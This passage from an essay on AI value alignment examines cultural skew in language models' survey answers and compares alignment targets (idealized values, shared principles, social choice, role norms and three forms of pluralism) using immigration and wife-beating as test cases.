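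The judging also has problems. The judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also among the models tested. They agreed with human verdicts on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about one answer in seven is a violation, a judge that never found any would be right about 86% of the time. Some answers counted as violations only report facts. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that a country "fairly often" prevents opposition candidates from running, the judges counted this as violating political rights, although reporting an abuse doesn't mean approving of it.

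The experiment is therefore weak evidence that making models less WEIRD makes them less respectful of human rights. The survey figures alone show that a majority can hold a view that harms other people, and that matching the majority more accurately does not make the view better.

### Why the skew is not harmless either

The opposite mistake is to think that perhaps developers should leave a WEIRD skew alone if it makes a model condemn wife-beating. Zhou and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that the models' fit with WEIRD countries may promote fairness and equality.

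But the skew extends well beyond human rights, to how much to trust institutions, how important religion is, and how far to put a career before family obligations. Human-rights charters contain no rule that a woman with frail parents should take a job abroad. Closely matching the views of WEIRD populations also doesn't guarantee good answers about rights. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, and that men should be the ones to provide for the family.

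Some of the skewed answers may be wrong for the person asking. When asked how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives in the neighborhood, GPT-3.5 chose "not at all". Among those surveyed, 77% of Singaporeans but only 23% of Kenyans answered similarly. For a user in Nairobi, the model's answer is a poor guess about her neighborhood rather than a more enlightened value.

The case against wife-beating rests on what violence does to women, not on Western opinion, and the regional charters also protect dignity and equality. Zhou and colleagues add that some countries outside the WEIRD group, such as Costa Rica, protect human rights strongly. A developer who wants a model to respect those rights can aim for them directly, without also giving it German levels of trust in the police.

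### Ideals, principles, votes and roles

If matching the public is not enough and a Western default is not a safe substitute, developers need another target. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wish they were. It should act where these idealized wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Prejudices that depend on false beliefs would presumably drop out of these wishes.

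The main objection is that nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge, or how to find out. The result may depend on where people start and on what counts as an improvement. For example, a believer who thinks doubting scripture is a fault will not accept a procedure that treats more doubt as progress.

This ideal explains part of the dispute over Barnett's argument. GPT-4 knows "human values" fairly well if the term means what people say when asked, but good answers to today's moral questions do not show that a model knows the values people would settle on after long reflection. Barnett regards those idealized values as something to aspire to, not as the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe.

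Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things an AI could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. A user may instruct an AI to plan a crash diet, but she probably intends to lose weight without falling ill, and seeing a doctor may serve her interests better. Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse despite disagreeing about morality. Human rights are one candidate, since people can support them for different religious or secular reasons.

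However, principles that everyone can accept tend to be vague, and people often disagree about how to apply them. Two of Zhou's researchers, working from the same document, disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates human rights or is a personal preference.

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Feedback training already combines the ratings of people who disagree, usually without anyone deliberately choosing the voting rule. Developers who applied the theory would have to decide openly who takes part, what they vote on and how the votes count.

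But voting does not always produce a clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three replies to a political question: taking a side, giving both sides, and declining to answer.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a side | Give both sides | Decline |
| 2 | Give both sides | Decline | Take a side |
| 3 | Decline | Take a side | Give both sides |

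Two-thirds of people prefer a reply that takes a side to one that gives both sides, two-thirds prefer giving both sides to declining to answer, and two-thirds prefer declining to taking a side. Whichever reply the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another. Even when a vote has a clear winner, the winning view can be a prejudice, so most supporters of voting would also want some rights that no vote can remove.

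*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. We judge a doctor, for example, by the norms of medicine, not by whether she shares her patients' politics. This approach is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which may serve as a tutor, a secretary and a confidant within an hour. Existing norms may also favor whoever had the power to set them.

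Written company guidelines partly resemble this approach. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that instructions such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest" do not define what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm, so a model has to fill the gaps from its training data. It proposes "thick" models of value, which would represent such relationships explicitly, though somebody would still have to decide what those relationships are.

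### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model can accommodate disagreement without choosing a single set of values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do.

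Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and people often disagree about this. A steerable model may tell users only what their own group already thinks, or argue for a harmful view on request. A distributional model reproduces majority prejudice by design, and two people who ask it the same question may get opposite answers by chance.

A survey question about immigration shows how the proposals differ. Zhou and colleagues report that 71% of people in the Netherlands agree that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, compared with 19% in Iraq. Many people probably answer partly to say whether they welcome immigration, even though the statement sounds almost factual.

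| Target | Likely answer to the immigration question |
|---|---|
| Idealized values | Whatever Dutch and Iraqi people would agree on after learning and reflecting more, and no side if they would still disagree |
| Principles people could accept | An account of the evidence that treats immigrants and their critics with respect and leaves the judgment to the user |
| Social choice | "Agree" if only the Dutch vote, and "disagree" if only Iraqis do. With equal weight for each country, 45% agree |
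| Role-based norms | Both positions from a civics tutor, but one side's case from a party's speechwriting tool |
| Overton pluralism | The main reasons for agreeing and for disagreeing, in one reply |
| Steerable pluralism | "Agree" when answering as a typical Dutch person, and "disagree" as a typical Iraqi |
| Distributional pluralism | "Agree" in 71% of replies when set to match the Dutch, and in 19% when set to match Iraqis |

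Most of these answers are defensible on immigration, but they differ more sharply on wife-beating. A distributional model set to match Tajikistan would usually give an answer other than "never justifiable", and a steerable model asked to answer as a typical Tajik would defend exceptions. That may be what a sociologist wants from a simulation, but it would be a terrible answer to give a woman who asks whether her husband was entitled to hit her. An Overton-pluralistic model would avoid this only if its makers judged defenses of wife-beating unreasonable, so they could not leave every moral judgment to the public.

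### Which targets the skew undermines

The skew most damages distributional pluralism, because a skewed model by definition does not match the population. Steerable pluralism can tolerate a skewed default, but it fails when a prompt makes the model stereotype a group or flatten the differences within it, as prompts that name a country or group often do. Overton pluralism fails if the model omits a view or words it weakly. The finding that chatbots rarely mention religion when they answer ethical questions suggests that this already happens.

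A language model's errors about a group's values don't affect social choice if the voters are real people from all the groups concerned. But if developers simulated the voters to save money, the model's errors about Iraqis, for example, would distort the votes counted as Iraqi. A small or unrepresentative group of human raters would cause a similar problem.

The skew is a good reason not to let a current model work out people's idealized values. A model that describes what Iraqis would want after reflection may be describing how they would become more like the Dutch, and no survey could check its answer. The skew is not an objection to idealized values as a goal, since today's opinions are only their starting point.

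Principles and role-based norms are the least affected, because their authority depends on whether people can accept them, not on how closely a model matches public opinion. But a model still has to interpret them. A rule to protect users' long-term wellbeing could lead to different advice for the woman with frail parents, depending on whether the model counts having looked after them as part of her wellbeing or as something that reduces it.
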